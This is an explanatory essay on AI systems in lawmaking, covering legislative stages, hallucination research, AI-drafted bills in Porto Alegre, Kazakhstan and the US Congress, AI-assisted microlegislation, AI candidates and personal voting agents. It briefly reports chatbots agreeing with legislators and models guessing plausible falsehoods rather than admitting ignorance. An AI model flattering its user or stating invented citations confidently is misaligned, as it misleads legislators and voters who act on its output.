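# Whether AI systems should take part in lawmaking, and what honesty should be required of them

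## The stages of lawmaking and the roles a machine could take

Lawmaking turns a policy into rules that bind everyone in a territory. In a democracy, elected representatives make the decisions, but they rely on reading and writing done by a much larger number of officials, lawyers and aides. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI systems have taken over some of that work. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, recalls that the American congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT in 2023 to generate a resolution, which he called the first federal legislation written by AI. This was a novelty then, but staff in several legislatures now do similar things routinely. McQue found no regulation that limits the use of AI in writing laws or requires a human drafter.

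Some writers want machines to go much further and stand for office, vote on behalf of individual citizens, or govern. Here, "political machine" means any AI system that drafts, advises, speaks, negotiates, votes or decides in politics, however independent it is. (In the older American sense, the phrase means a party organisation that trades favours for votes.) Political machines raise the questions of which parts of lawmaking people should hand to them and what standard of honesty to demand of them.

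### One bill, from problem to review

Suppose a British government wants to change how the state regulates water companies. Other countries arrange the steps of lawmaking differently, but most have some version of each.

A bill starts with a problem, which may reach ministers through complaints about sewage, a regulator's findings or a newspaper campaign. Officials work out possible remedies and put them to the public. The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a handbook for the officials who manage bills, describes the normal sequence as a green paper to open the discussion, a white paper with the main proposals in more detail, and one or more rounds of consultation.

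A Cabinet committee must then approve the policy before anyone may send instructions to the drafters. Another committee, which manages the legislative programme, must find the bill a slot. It usually receives about twice as many bids as it has slots, so many bills go no further.

Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafting lawyers, turn the department's instructions into clauses. The department comments, and the two sides redraft until they have a final version. Meanwhile, officials write explanatory notes and, where the bill regulates business or public services, an assessment of its likely effects. The minister in charge signs a statement on the bill's compatibility with the European Convention on Human Rights, which is printed on the bill's front page.

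In the UK Parliament, a bill's first reading is a formality. In the House of Commons, a clerk reads out the short title and a minister nods. At second reading, members debate the bill's general principles. A committee then examines the text clause by clause and considers amendments, usually after hearing from experts and interest groups. Report stage gives the whole House another chance to amend the bill, and at third reading the House decides whether to pass it. The bill then goes through broadly the same stages in the other House, and the first House must consider any changes the second has made. Once the two Houses agree, the bill receives Royal Assent and becomes law, as UK Parliament's *Bill stages* explains.

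An Act may take effect immediately or on a set date, as the Open University's *Third reading* explains. From then on, the regulator, the companies and the courts have to apply the text as it stands. Some years later, Parliament may review how the Act has worked, which is called post-legislative scrutiny, and sometimes it finds the next problem that way.

Ministers settle the policy and members of the two Houses vote on the text, but these decisions are a very small part of the work. Nearly all the rest is finding, reading, comparing, summarising and writing, which a language model can at least attempt.

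### Why a language model can state falsehoods fluently

A large language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word in a text is. It writes by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities come from a first phase of training, called pretraining, in which developers run the program on an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit. That writing isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model produces.) Large models rarely misspell, because spelling follows regular patterns, but there is no pattern from which to predict a stranger's birthday. A model that has seen too little about that birthday will still produce a plausible date.

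*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's account, proves this as a theorem. A pretrained model's error rate in writing valid statements is at least about twice its error rate in the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, less two correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. When the facts are arbitrary, judging is close to guesswork, so the model will also make errors in writing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Many of the facts a legislator asks for are similarly arbitrary. Nobody can infer the section number of a rarely cited Act, or the date a minor regulation came into force, from general patterns in legal prose.

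Developers then train the model further, partly on human ratings. This phase could teach it to admit ignorance, but the incentives often favor guessing. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human raters also often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

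OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own small models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Both models date from 2025 and are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that a model can score higher on accuracy while giving many more wrong answers.

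Researchers disagree about whether developers could eliminate hallucination entirely. Kalai and colleagues hold that it is avoidable in principle, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. That proof defines hallucination as any output that differs from the correct answer. Read literally, this definition includes "I don't know", so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The paper also cites evidence that larger models carry a usable signal of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

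Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to fitting a model to language in general, whatever the mechanism. They reject the explanation that the program "only predicts the next word", since people also produce one word at a time. Their analysis also covers systems that search for documents before answering. In practice, readers of legal text can no longer treat precision as evidence of accuracy. A human lawyer who cites section 47(3)(b) has probably looked it up, but a language model can produce the same citation just as fluently whether or not the subsection exists.

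### Seven roles

The roles that people have given machines in politics, or proposed for them, can be roughly ranked by how much authority the machine gets.

- A research assistant finds and explains things. The Canadian MP Scott Reid, in CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), describes asking an AI tool, in the middle of question period, which rule of the House a heckler was breaking.
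- A drafter writes the text of a bill or an amendment. Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, used its own platform to draft a bill on children's online safety, the country's first AI-generated bill according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*.
- A reader of public submissions sorts what citizens send in. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports the British government's claim that its tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes in about two hours.
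- A mediator looks for wording that people who disagree can all accept. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe an experiment in which a language model wrote group statements from private opinions, and participants preferred them to statements that humans had written.
- A personal delegate learns one citizen's views and acts on them. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving every citizen a bot that would negotiate laws with everyone else's bots, an idea that Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, examines at length.
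- A candidate or member seeks or holds a seat. Lechterman's example is Alisa, a chatbot that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018.
- A ruler makes binding decisions on its own judgement. This is algocracy, and so far it exists only as a thought experiment: Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that reads everything ever digitised and then governs by its own view of justice.

The question "Should AI take part in lawmaking?" covers all seven tasks at once, so a plain yes or no is of little use. Checking cross-references is a humbler task than any of the seven. When a bill renumbers the sections of an older Act, clauses elsewhere may end up referring to the wrong provision. A machine can list the suspect clauses, and a lawyer can confirm each one by reading it. The usual objections to a machine that votes are that nobody elected it, it has no stake in the result, and it removes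 a decision from public argument among citizens. None of these applies to a machine that checks cross-references. Stokel-Walker describes a case of roughly this kind in Estonia, where a member of the public built an AI error finder that flagged a flaw in gambling legislation that was letting online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax.

The checker raises a different kind of objection. It may miss problems, and staff who trust it may stop looking for them. Both risks can be measured, and better software or procedures can address them.

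Objections to the more ambitious roles also differ in whether they weaken as the technology improves. Lechterman doubts that a chatbot could do a politician's job, which includes striking compromises with colleagues, managing staff and sitting on committees as well as answering questions and voting. But he grants that an advanced AI agent might one day do all of it better than most humans. Greater accuracy would not resolve his worry about the algocrat, which is that people might find themselves alienated from even good laws if those laws did not come from their own agency.

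### Influence and authority

In lawmaking, authority is the recognised power to make a decision binding, and influence is anything that changes what the holder of that power decides. British ministers and members of Parliament have authority over a bill. Parliamentary Counsel, who may write every word of it, can only influence it, as can lobbyists, journalists and experts who give evidence to a committee. Democracies have always let unelected people influence laws but reserved authority for elected ones.

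Most official defences of AI in parliaments rest on this distinction. Roberta Metsola, the President of the European Parliament, told members that AI can help draft amendments but that elected representatives must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). In Kazakhstan, Qazinform reports, the deputy Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva went further and said that AI neither makes legal decisions nor determines the content of public policy. Her first claim is well supported, since deputies reviewed the AI's proposals and people keep the authority to decide. Her second is harder to accept, because the deputy speaker said the AI platform helped develop the bill's measures, including parental controls across all platforms, and a system that proposes measures has some influence on policy.

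A machine's formal authority in lawmaking can be entirely separate from its influence. Summerfield and colleagues cite a law written entirely by a language model, which the legislature of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed in November 2023. The law binds because the legislature voted for it, and the model's authorship doesn't affect its legal force. Similarly, if one machine held a seat in the House of Commons, it would have formal authority but, with one vote among 650, would hardly ever change a result. A second machine with no seat could shape a whole programme of legislation if every minister read its summary of public opinion. The scale of roles therefore measures how much people formally hand over to a machine, and is a poor guide to how much influence the machine will have.

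At this stage, reserving authority to humans can also become a formality. A member who votes for whatever the machine drafted, without the time or knowledge to disagree, still has authority but no longer exercises much judgement. Stokel-Walker similarly argues that once officials use the output of consultation tools for consequential decisions, the method of filtering becomes part of the decision. Summerfield and colleagues add that voters may then be unable to tell whether a human or a machine made the final choice, and so whom to blame when a policy fails.

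### What may a machine say?

Legislators already use AI to write speeches. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* estimates that AI drafts one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. The estimate depends on Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text and whose makers claim one false alarm in 24,000. Someone has to decide what these drafting tools may write. If a member asks for a speech containing a false statistic, a tool could refuse to include it or do as asked. If a member asks for a one-sided case, it could write one, as any human speechwriter does, or include the other side anyway. Requiring honesty could mean requiring a tool to state only what it believes or only what is true, and it is not obvious that a language model believes anything.

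The honesty required of a machine bears on what role it should have, because a legislator who takes a machine's advice is acting on statements she has not verified. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, told McQue that she regularly uses language models to condense long bills into a few sentences and to explain them to constituents. If such a summary left out an important exception, the error could decide her vote even though she holds all the authority. She could vote for something other than what she thought she was voting for, and her constituents would misunderstand the bill too.

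The obvious remedy, checking everything, can take lawyers more time than AI drafting saves staff. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that staff in the US Congress have been drafting bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that congressional lawyers say repairing the results takes longer than drafting them. Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, relays Politico's finding that error-riddled AI-drafted bills have swamped the House Office of Legislative Counsel.

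The harder it is for a legislator to check a machine's output, the more reliable the machine needs to be. Reid could have confirmed his point of order by opening the rulebook. The British officials who used Consult followed it with 22 hours of expert checks, or about a second and a half for each of the 50,000 responses. The experts can hardly have read them all, so they must have relied on the themes or on a sample. For the responses the experts didn't read, ministers depended on the tool to report correctly what the public wrote.

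## Drafting laws and advising legislators

Legislators routinely vote on text that someone else wrote, as British ministers do with clauses drafted by Parliamentary Counsel. So writing the text of a law doesn't by itself make a language model the law's author in any sense that should worry voters.

To judge who authored a law, it is more useful to ask who chose the policy, who chose the words, and who could have noticed if the words changed the policy. Suppose a legislator decides what a law should do, a machine drafts it, and someone who knows her decision reads the draft with enough time and skill to spot a departure from it. The machine has then done a drafting lawyer's job. But if the draft contains a rule that nobody decided on and nobody was in a position to notice, the machine has in effect made law, even though only people voted.

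The wording of a bill is hard to separate from its policy. Wade Ballou, who led the US House Office of Legislative Counsel until 2024, says AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. A $1,000 credit takes up to $1,000 off a person's tax bill. A $1,000 deduction only reduces her taxable income, so it saves her $220 if her rate is 22%, and nothing if she owes no tax. A grant can go to her whether or not she owes tax. A human drafter given a vague instruction can ask the sponsor which of these he meant. If a model picks one without asking, its choice determines who gets the money.

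### Porto Alegre's water meters

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a municipal law that would stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* reproduces his prompt, which shows that he chose the main policy himself. ChatGPT replied with eight articles and a rationale, and the text went into the council's system unchanged as a draft bill, according to a document on the council's website.

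ChatGPT had also added a proposal of its own, that owners should pay no water bill until the department replaced the meter. Rosário liked the idea and kept it, "even though it wasn't mine", according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). He adopted it knowingly, as he might have adopted a lobbyist's suggestion, so it seems fair to treat the choice as his.

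His 35 colleagues are a harder case. They could read every clause before they approved the bill unanimously, but Rosário hid where it came from. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) quotes him as saying that the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had revealed its origin. He evidently thought the origin would matter to them. A councillor who skims a colleague's bill probably assumes that the colleague has thought about each article, but here a program had produced them in seconds.

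Some of the human checks did work. ChatGPT's rationale broke off because of a length limit, and Rosário didn't notice until the council's drafting section told him. The text also changed before it became law, though it isn't clear who or what changed it. ChatGPT's first reply had eight articles, but Porto Alegre City Council's *Lei Complementar nº 993, de 23 de novembro de 2023* (2023) inserts a single article into a 1987 law on water and sewage. The final wording lets the department charge for a new meter if it can prove that the user was negligent. A clause on periods without a working meter applies only where the department misses a deadline, which looks like a narrower version of ChatGPT's idea.

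It was also an easy test. Rosário picked a "purposefully boring" measure that he expected to pass, according to To Vima. A unanimous vote on stolen water meters is weak evidence of how well a council would catch what an AI added to a long or contentious bill.

### Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates

AI had a larger part in shaping the policy in Kazakhstan's bill on children's online safety. People chose to legislate on the subject, but the parliament's platform, AI-Quryltai, helped define both the problem and the remedies. It first analysed citizens' appeals, parents' concerns and foreign practice, and gave the drafting deputies an assessment of the problem. A legal model with a database of more than 800,000 legal acts then helped draft the text, which runs to more than 120 amendments, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*.

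Many people have had a chance to notice mistakes in the bill. Qazinform reports that invited lawyers and security experts helped the deputies review the platform's proposals, and that the bill now goes to the government while a working group continues to revise it. This is much more scrutiny than Rosário's colleagues knew was needed.

The longer-term design is more worrying. The developers want AI-Quryltai to analyse problems, draft laws, check them for corruption risks and legal conflicts, model their effects and monitor how they work. If the platform misread citizens' complaints, the error could carry through to the draft, the impact assessment and the later review. The plan leaves the final professional assessment to specialists, but they could catch such an error only if they had information from outside the platform. The system is still being piloted, and the published accounts of it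 come from the state news agency, whose reports quote no critics.

The Emirati plan is more ambitious. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and to speed up legislation, with a government target of up to 70%. By suggesting updates, the AI would help decide which laws the state reopens, a choice that ministers compete over in Britain.

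*AI-Generated Law*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that the main danger comes from the people directing the AI. The UAE is a federation of monarchies without direct elections of legislators, and AI would give its hereditary rulers new ways to enact the policies they already prefer. On this view, the policy clearly comes from people, but the country lacks an independent body whose members could notice a bad clause and refuse to pass it, and AI drafting does not provide one.

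### What legislatures gain

Many legislators have too little help. Noveck (2025) told a US House committee that congressional committee staff are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980. In-house expertise at Congress's research service, audit office and budget office has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision reduced judges' deference to federal agencies, which puts more pressure on Congress to settle technical questions itself.

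State legislators can have very little support. Members in Vermont have no offices or paid staff, Monique Priestley told McQue. She used language models to compare how other states protect the data they hold, and found a law in California. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and introduced a bill based on the Californian one. She might have missed that law without the models, but she chose it herself and checked it with people who knew the subject.

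The law professor Ryan Calo tells McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, and that AI might do better than some of them. He adds that senior staff and members then vet the interns' drafts.

Spoken advice from a chatbot gets less checking than a written draft because it leaves nothing for a colleague to mark up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. He compares it to talking with an expert, but admits that a listener can't know whether the answers are entirely correct. Priestley also warns that legislators often want support for something they already hope to pass, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

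Several parliaments have picked more limited jobs for AI. Stokel-Walker describes these:

- The Italian Senate groups similar amendments, finds overlaps and flags possible filibusters. The Chamber of Deputies backs GENAI4LEX-B, a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards.
- Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a program that analyses and classifies legislative material, with an internal chatbot. It is also making it easier for staff to use commercial models.
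- New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause, with explicit attention to over-reliance and to who controls the data.

A clerk who trusts the groupings could overlook an amendment that differs from others in its group by one important word, even though none of these tools is supposed to choose policy.

The best evidence for machine checking comes from Estonia, because the cost of the error is known. A citizen's error finder found a flaw in the country's gambling tax that was costing the state about €24 million a year. Since the state was already losing money, the officials and legislators who handled the text must have missed the flaw. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged the Estonian parliament to consider using AI to look for errors. One success doesn't show how many false alarms such a tool raises,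 which matters because a lawyer has to examine each of them. But stopping a loss of €2 million a month would save Estonia enough to pay for many hours of lawyers' time spent on false alarms.

### Faulty drafts, and where the time goes

AI has created more work for the lawyers who check bills in the US House, and some of its errors are easy to miss. A definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme, and a wrong citation can amend the wrong provision. Meanwhile, the lawyers' average experience has fallen 22% since the 116th Congress, which ended in January 2021, and 58% of them have served for less than ten years, according to The Next Web.

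There is good reason to believe that faulty AI drafts are a problem for the office but, despite the headlines, little evidence yet of how big a problem. Warren Burke, who heads the office, wrote in March 2026 that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether a person or a computer wrote it, often takes much longer to revise. But the claim that repairing an AI draft takes longer than writing the text from scratch comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office on technology. Politico, which broke the story, interviewed eight current and former officials and others who work or have worked with the office. It also cited a 72% rise in requests, from 3,271 to 5,623, but that figure covers only the first 60 days of the present Congress. Over the first 13 months the rise was 5.7%, and neither figure separates AI drafts from other requests.

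According to the same report, no bill that either chamber has voted on has turned out to be entirely AI-written. The office's review seems to be working, though it puts some burden on the reviewers.

The office's own Comparative Print Suite may offer a way to avoid part of this. It shows exactly how a bill would change the US Code, and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. For legal text, an error message is much more useful than a chatbot's plausible guess, because a lawyer then knows where to look.

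Faster drafting may not produce faster laws. Schneier on Security argues that drafting is rarely the bottleneck, because people spend far longer amending, bargaining and reaching agreement. In Britain, for example, quicker drafts wouldn't create more slots in the legislative programme. The objection is weaker for a legislator without staff, who may have no draft to bargain over.

The same essay suggests that AI's real contribution would be complexity, since a model could write separate rules for thousands of special cases. A reader commented that this is paradoxical, because if the model applies a general principle faithfully, the law might as well state the principle, and if it applies the principle badly, the law fills up with bad rules. This objection seems too hasty, because people planning their affairs often want to know in advance how a principle applies to them, and detailed rules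 let them find out. But each added rule could also contain a mistake or a favour to somebody.

### Tests of quality in 2026

FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that when the Congressional Research Service tried AI on its backlog of bill summaries, less than 3% of the results met its standards. Professional standards may demand much more than accuracy, so the rejected summaries did not necessarily contain falsehoods. The service was also telling Congress that $1.6 million would help it hire AI staff and obtain a specialised model. The trial didn't measure how well models draft ordinary statutes. Still, the result is poor, and legislators already use chatbots to summarise bills.

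In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models draft an imaginary constitution for a community of AI agents. In each session a single model played several characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated and then voted on clauses. Six families of models produced 627 clauses in 40 sessions. Most of the clauses combined familiar legal ideas with technical vocabulary, for example turning the privacy of the home into a private encrypted memory. The models treated an agent's ability to modify itself like human learning and didn't work out what would be different. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that such a system can assist human lawmakers but can't replace them.

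An exercise with no budget, existing statutes or affected voters provides little evidence about whether a model can amend a tax code. Its most relevant finding for legislatures may be how much the model families differed. Half of the clauses written by Z-AI's model concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of GPT-OSS's. If similar leanings appear in ordinary drafting, a parliament that buys one company's tool may get that model's preferences wherever its instructions leave a gap. Calo also worries that models trained on existing laws will pull new ones towards past practice.

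### Microlegislation

Some people would want a draft law to depart from its stated policy without anyone noticing. The political scientist Amy McKay coined "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways a reader wouldn't expect. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, published on Schneier on Security, describes how AI could mass-produce microlegislation.

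An invented clause in the British water bill shows how small the change can be. Suppose a company must pay £10,000 for each hour beyond 12 that it discharges untreated sewage in a week. An amendment changes "12 hours" to "12 consecutive hours". One company's storm tanks overflow six times in a wet week, for five hours each time. It would pay £180,000 under the original clause but nothing under the amended one, because no single overflow reaches 12 hours. If it has 20 such weeks a year, the amendment saves it £3.6 million annually. Another company, with a single 15-hour spill, pays £30,000 under either version. The sponsor can describe the amendment as a clarification aimed at serious incidents, and may honestly believe it.

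A lobbyist could first use a language model trained on past bills and amendments to try thousands of small changes to every clause and estimate which ones a human reader would recognise as important. The model could make this estimate by summarising the bill with and without each change. If a change adds the word "consecutive" and both summaries still read "fines companies for long sewage spills", a member who relies on summaries will probably miss the change.

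The next step is to work out who gains. In the sewage case, this takes simple arithmetic on the client's own discharge records. For most laws it is harder, because someone has to turn legal text into terms that an economic model can use, which Schneier and Sanders call the real challenge. In an early experiment, Nay, a legal-informatics researcher at Stanford, asked GPT-3.5 whether particular congressional bills were relevant to particular companies. It was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, while answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9%. It also wrote a letter in which a drug company supported government negotiation of drug prices, a policy drug companies would be unlikely to want. That model is long obsolete, so the result is a poor guide to what a lobbyist could do now.

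The last step is to predict which amendments could pass, and with whose help. McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign donations of 866 lobbying groups. She traced some amendments directly to lobbyists' comments, and found that a group's donations to senators on the committee raised its amendments' chances. A program could learn from such records which endorsements, news stories or donations are likely to change particular votes. Schneier and Sanders take her work as proof that computers can predict whether an amendment will pass. That may be optimistic, because her study covers only one committee and one bill, although the company FiscalNote already sells forecasts of bill outcomes.

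The full system was hypothetical when it was described in 2023. Priestley told McQue about a cruder risk, that a committee chair might accept a lobbyist's AI-written text that no legislative lawyer had reviewed. Priestley knew of no case where this had happened.

It is unclear who would benefit most from cheaper analysis. Nay suggests it could help charities and individual citizens, who can't afford a team of lobbyists. Schneier and Sanders expect it to favour people who are already powerful, because AI can't supply access to legislators or money for campaigns. Both views could be right, since a charity might use an inexpensive chatbot to find an important word in a bill and still be unable to get a meeting about it.

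A legislature could use the same method to defend itself. Before the vote, its staff would run every water company's discharge records through both versions of the clause and list the differences. One company would stand out, gaining £3.6 million, and staff could then look up its lobbying and donations. Because this check examines the amendment's effects, it works whether a person or a machine wrote the word. Detecting AI authorship would be much less useful, since lobbyists will edit what their tools produce, and Schneier and Sanders think the mix of human and machine writing will be undetectable.

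The check is limited by the records staff can get, and a company will usually know more about its own tanks than Parliament does. Almost every amendment benefits somebody, often for good reasons, so people would still have to judge which gains are improper. The check also takes time. Schneier and Sanders want fewer enormous bills that must pass by a deadline, longer gaps between an amendment and the vote, and a rule requiring lobbyists to disclose their requests within days. When they wrote, North Dakota required lobbying reports only once a year, by which time the legislature had probably voted.

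## Representation: whether a machine can stand for voters

A program that drafts or checks a bill assists a sitting legislator. Some people have tried to give a program a seat of its own, and others would abolish seats and give every citizen a program that votes on her behalf. Both groups claim that the program would represent people, which is a stronger claim than saying it would be useful to them.

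A political representative is authorised by the people she represents, acts for them, and can lose her position if they turn against her. An MP who ignores her constituents for five years still has their authorisation, and they can still vote her out. A pollster's model that predicted their opinions perfectly would not be their representative, because they never chose it and couldn't dismiss it. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI should vote on behalf of people who own shares through mutual funds, and it too treats authorisation and accountability as fundamental.

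A representative can act as a delegate, who follows voters' instructions, or as a trustee, who uses her own judgement about what would be good for them. Suppose most voters in a constituency want heavy fines for sewage spills, and their MP learns in committee that the fines would bankrupt the local water company and leave its customers with the cost. A delegate votes for the fines anyway, while a trustee may vote against them and explain herself at the next election. Most human politicians do some of both.

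A machine could more easily be a delegate than a trustee, because people can test whether it has its instructions right and follows them. Fulay and colleagues describe their AI representatives as delegates, and contrast them with assemblies of randomly chosen investors, which would act more like trustees. Voters would need some reason to trust a machine trustee's judgement over their own, and a machine trustee accountable to nobody would be an algocrat.

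Fulay and colleagues also hope that models will eventually predict how a shareholder would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. Such a model would be a trustee rather than a better delegate. If it predicts that she would oppose a measure she now supports if she were well informed, she can't check this without doing the reading she wanted to avoid.

### Candidates with a person behind them

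Several AI candidates were mainly demonstrations, including three that Vuković describes. Nick Gerritsen created SAM, a chatbot, in New Zealand in 2017 and presented it as a neutral representative of all New Zealanders. The Russian technology company Yandex offered its chatbot Alisa as a potential presidential candidate that would make only rational decisions. Leader Lars, created by an artists' collective, leads Denmark's Synthetic Party and discusses politics with anyone who writes to it on the chat service Discord. Vuković does not say who would have taken a seat for any of the three, and gives no vote totals.

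The "AI mayor" who stood for election in 2018 in Tama, a city in western Tokyo, was legally a man, 44-year-old Michihito Matsuda, who urged voters to replace human politicians with AI (SoraNews24, 2018). His system was meant to analyse residents' opinions and requests and produce policies that benefited the majority. He came third with about 4,000 votes, well behind the incumbent, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) gives the figure as 4,013 but reports that the AI mayor reached a second round, which is hard to reconcile with the press report. The AI mayor stood again in 2022 and got 516 votes.

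AI Steve, an avatar of the businessman Steve Endacott, stood in Brighton Pavilion at the 2024 British general election with a more definite procedure. It could reportedly hold 10,000 conversations with voters at once, according to Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office*. The Conversation explained before the election that constituents would propose policies and vote on them. If elected, Endacott would sit in the Commons and carry out anything that more than 50% approved. He said he would do this even when he disagreed. AI Steve got 179 votes, or 0.3%, and came last of eight candidates, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

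The newest case is Gaitana IA, which appeared on Colombian ballot papers in March 2026 as a candidate for Indigenous representation in Congress. Its software organised users' proposals and searched them for consensus. *‘Gaitana IA’* (Acosta, 2026) reports that, had it won, the engineer Carlos Redondo Rincón would have sat in the Senate and the sociologist Luz Rincón in the lower house. Gaitana received under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat.

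In Tama, Brighton and Colombia, voters were really choosing people who promised to listen to a machine. Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, acknowledged this openly. Local law kept his chatbot VIC off the ballot, so he ran under his own name, promised that VIC would do "100% of the voting", and told people they would have to trust him. Popular Science notes that this trust becomes awkward when the machine recommends something against its creator's interests.

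It is also unclear whose instructions these candidates would have followed. Brighton Pavilion had 74,786 registered electors. If 1,000 of them had taken part in one of AI Steve's votes, 501 could have decided what the MP did. Gaitana's co-founder told Acosta that every decision needed the approval of at least 100 people, and that nobody can manipulate that many people without knowing who they are. But an organised group that could sign up 100 of its own members wouldn't need to manipulate strangers.

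A low vote count is weak evidence about how well a machine would represent people, because unknown candidates usually lose. The fall in Tama from 4,013 votes to 516 is slightly stronger evidence, because residents had already heard the idea by 2022. Vuković reports that Matsuda expected AI to make elections unnecessary by detecting everyone's political will in real time. Such a system might act for people, but like the pollster's model, it would lack their authorisation, and they would have no regular chance to remove it.

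### The parts of the job that aren't voting

Lechterman thinks the makers of chatbots meant for political office underestimate the job. An elected politician has to bargain, manage staff, do committee work, campaign for re-election, attend ceremonies, and meet people with a stake in a problem to find out what is wrong. He finds it inconceivable that a chatbot could do all this without human supervision.

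To the extent that the objection is about which tasks a machine can perform, it will weaken as AI agents improve, as Lechterman accepts. Bargaining is a more lasting problem for a machine that only follows instructions. Suppose Brighton's voters had told AI Steve to support a total ban on sewage discharges, and the government offered a partial ban in return for the MP's vote on another bill that afternoon. Endacott could have consulted the voters again and probably missed the deadline, or accepted the offer on his own judgement, as an ordinary MP would. Better software could consult people faster, but they would still need time to think about the offer. To bargain well, a delegate needs permission to give up some of what its voters asked for.

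### One person, one bot

Hidalgo's plan to give every citizen a bot avoids part of this problem by doing away with elected representatives. Lechterman contrasts it with the AI candidates, whose makers mostly complain that human politicians are corrupt, tired or ignorant, whereas Hidalgo objects to representation itself. Many people see elected representatives as a compromise, needed because millions of citizens can't meet and vote on everything, and he thinks software could make that compromise unnecessary.

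Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, sets out a similar model. Taken together, the two proposals would work roughly like this:

1. A citizen answers surveys and shares data with her own AI agent, which builds up a picture of her political opinions, her moral intuitions and how she would like the state to spend money.
2. She decides how much freedom to give the agent, and on which subjects she wants to decide for herself.
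3. When somebody proposes a law, every citizen's agent reads it. In Hidalgo's version the agents also design legislation and negotiate over it with one another.
4. Each agent votes as it expects its owner would want, unless she steps in.

For shareholders, Fulay and colleagues would add that the agent reports each vote with its reasons, so that the owner can correct it.

Personal delegates do better than MPs on authorisation and removal, at least in principle. A voter whose candidate loses is represented by somebody else's choice until the next election, whereas she could retrain or replace her own agent at any time. Her agent could also support one party's health policy and another's tax policy, while an election makes her choose one party's whole programme, which Gudiño-Rosero calls the bundle.

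The negotiation in step 3 requires more of an agent than voting does. To trade a concession on one bill for a gain on another, the agent needs information about how much its owner cares about each, and she may never have thought about that.

Lechterman has other doubts about direct democracy. Professional politicians may know more about policy than citizens do, or know whom to ask, and electing them frees everyone else to do work that suits them better. Direct democracy might also favour people with more education, leisure and motivation, even if everyone had an agent. Fulay and colleagues partly answer the worry about inequality by pointing out that passive people have almost no influence now. When the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible signed up. An agent could give the other 98% a voice with little effort on their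 part. But people who won't pick a policy from a short menu may not sit through an interview with an agent either, and then the agent would know very little about them.

A public website called Habermolt already lets people try something close to this (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *Habermolt*). An agent interviews its user and writes a memory of her views. On a schedule she sets, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows her well enough. It writes an opinion for her, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the other agents' statements. The site combines the rankings to choose a winning statement. She can edit the memory, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and a weekly email shows her one thing the agent did in her name.

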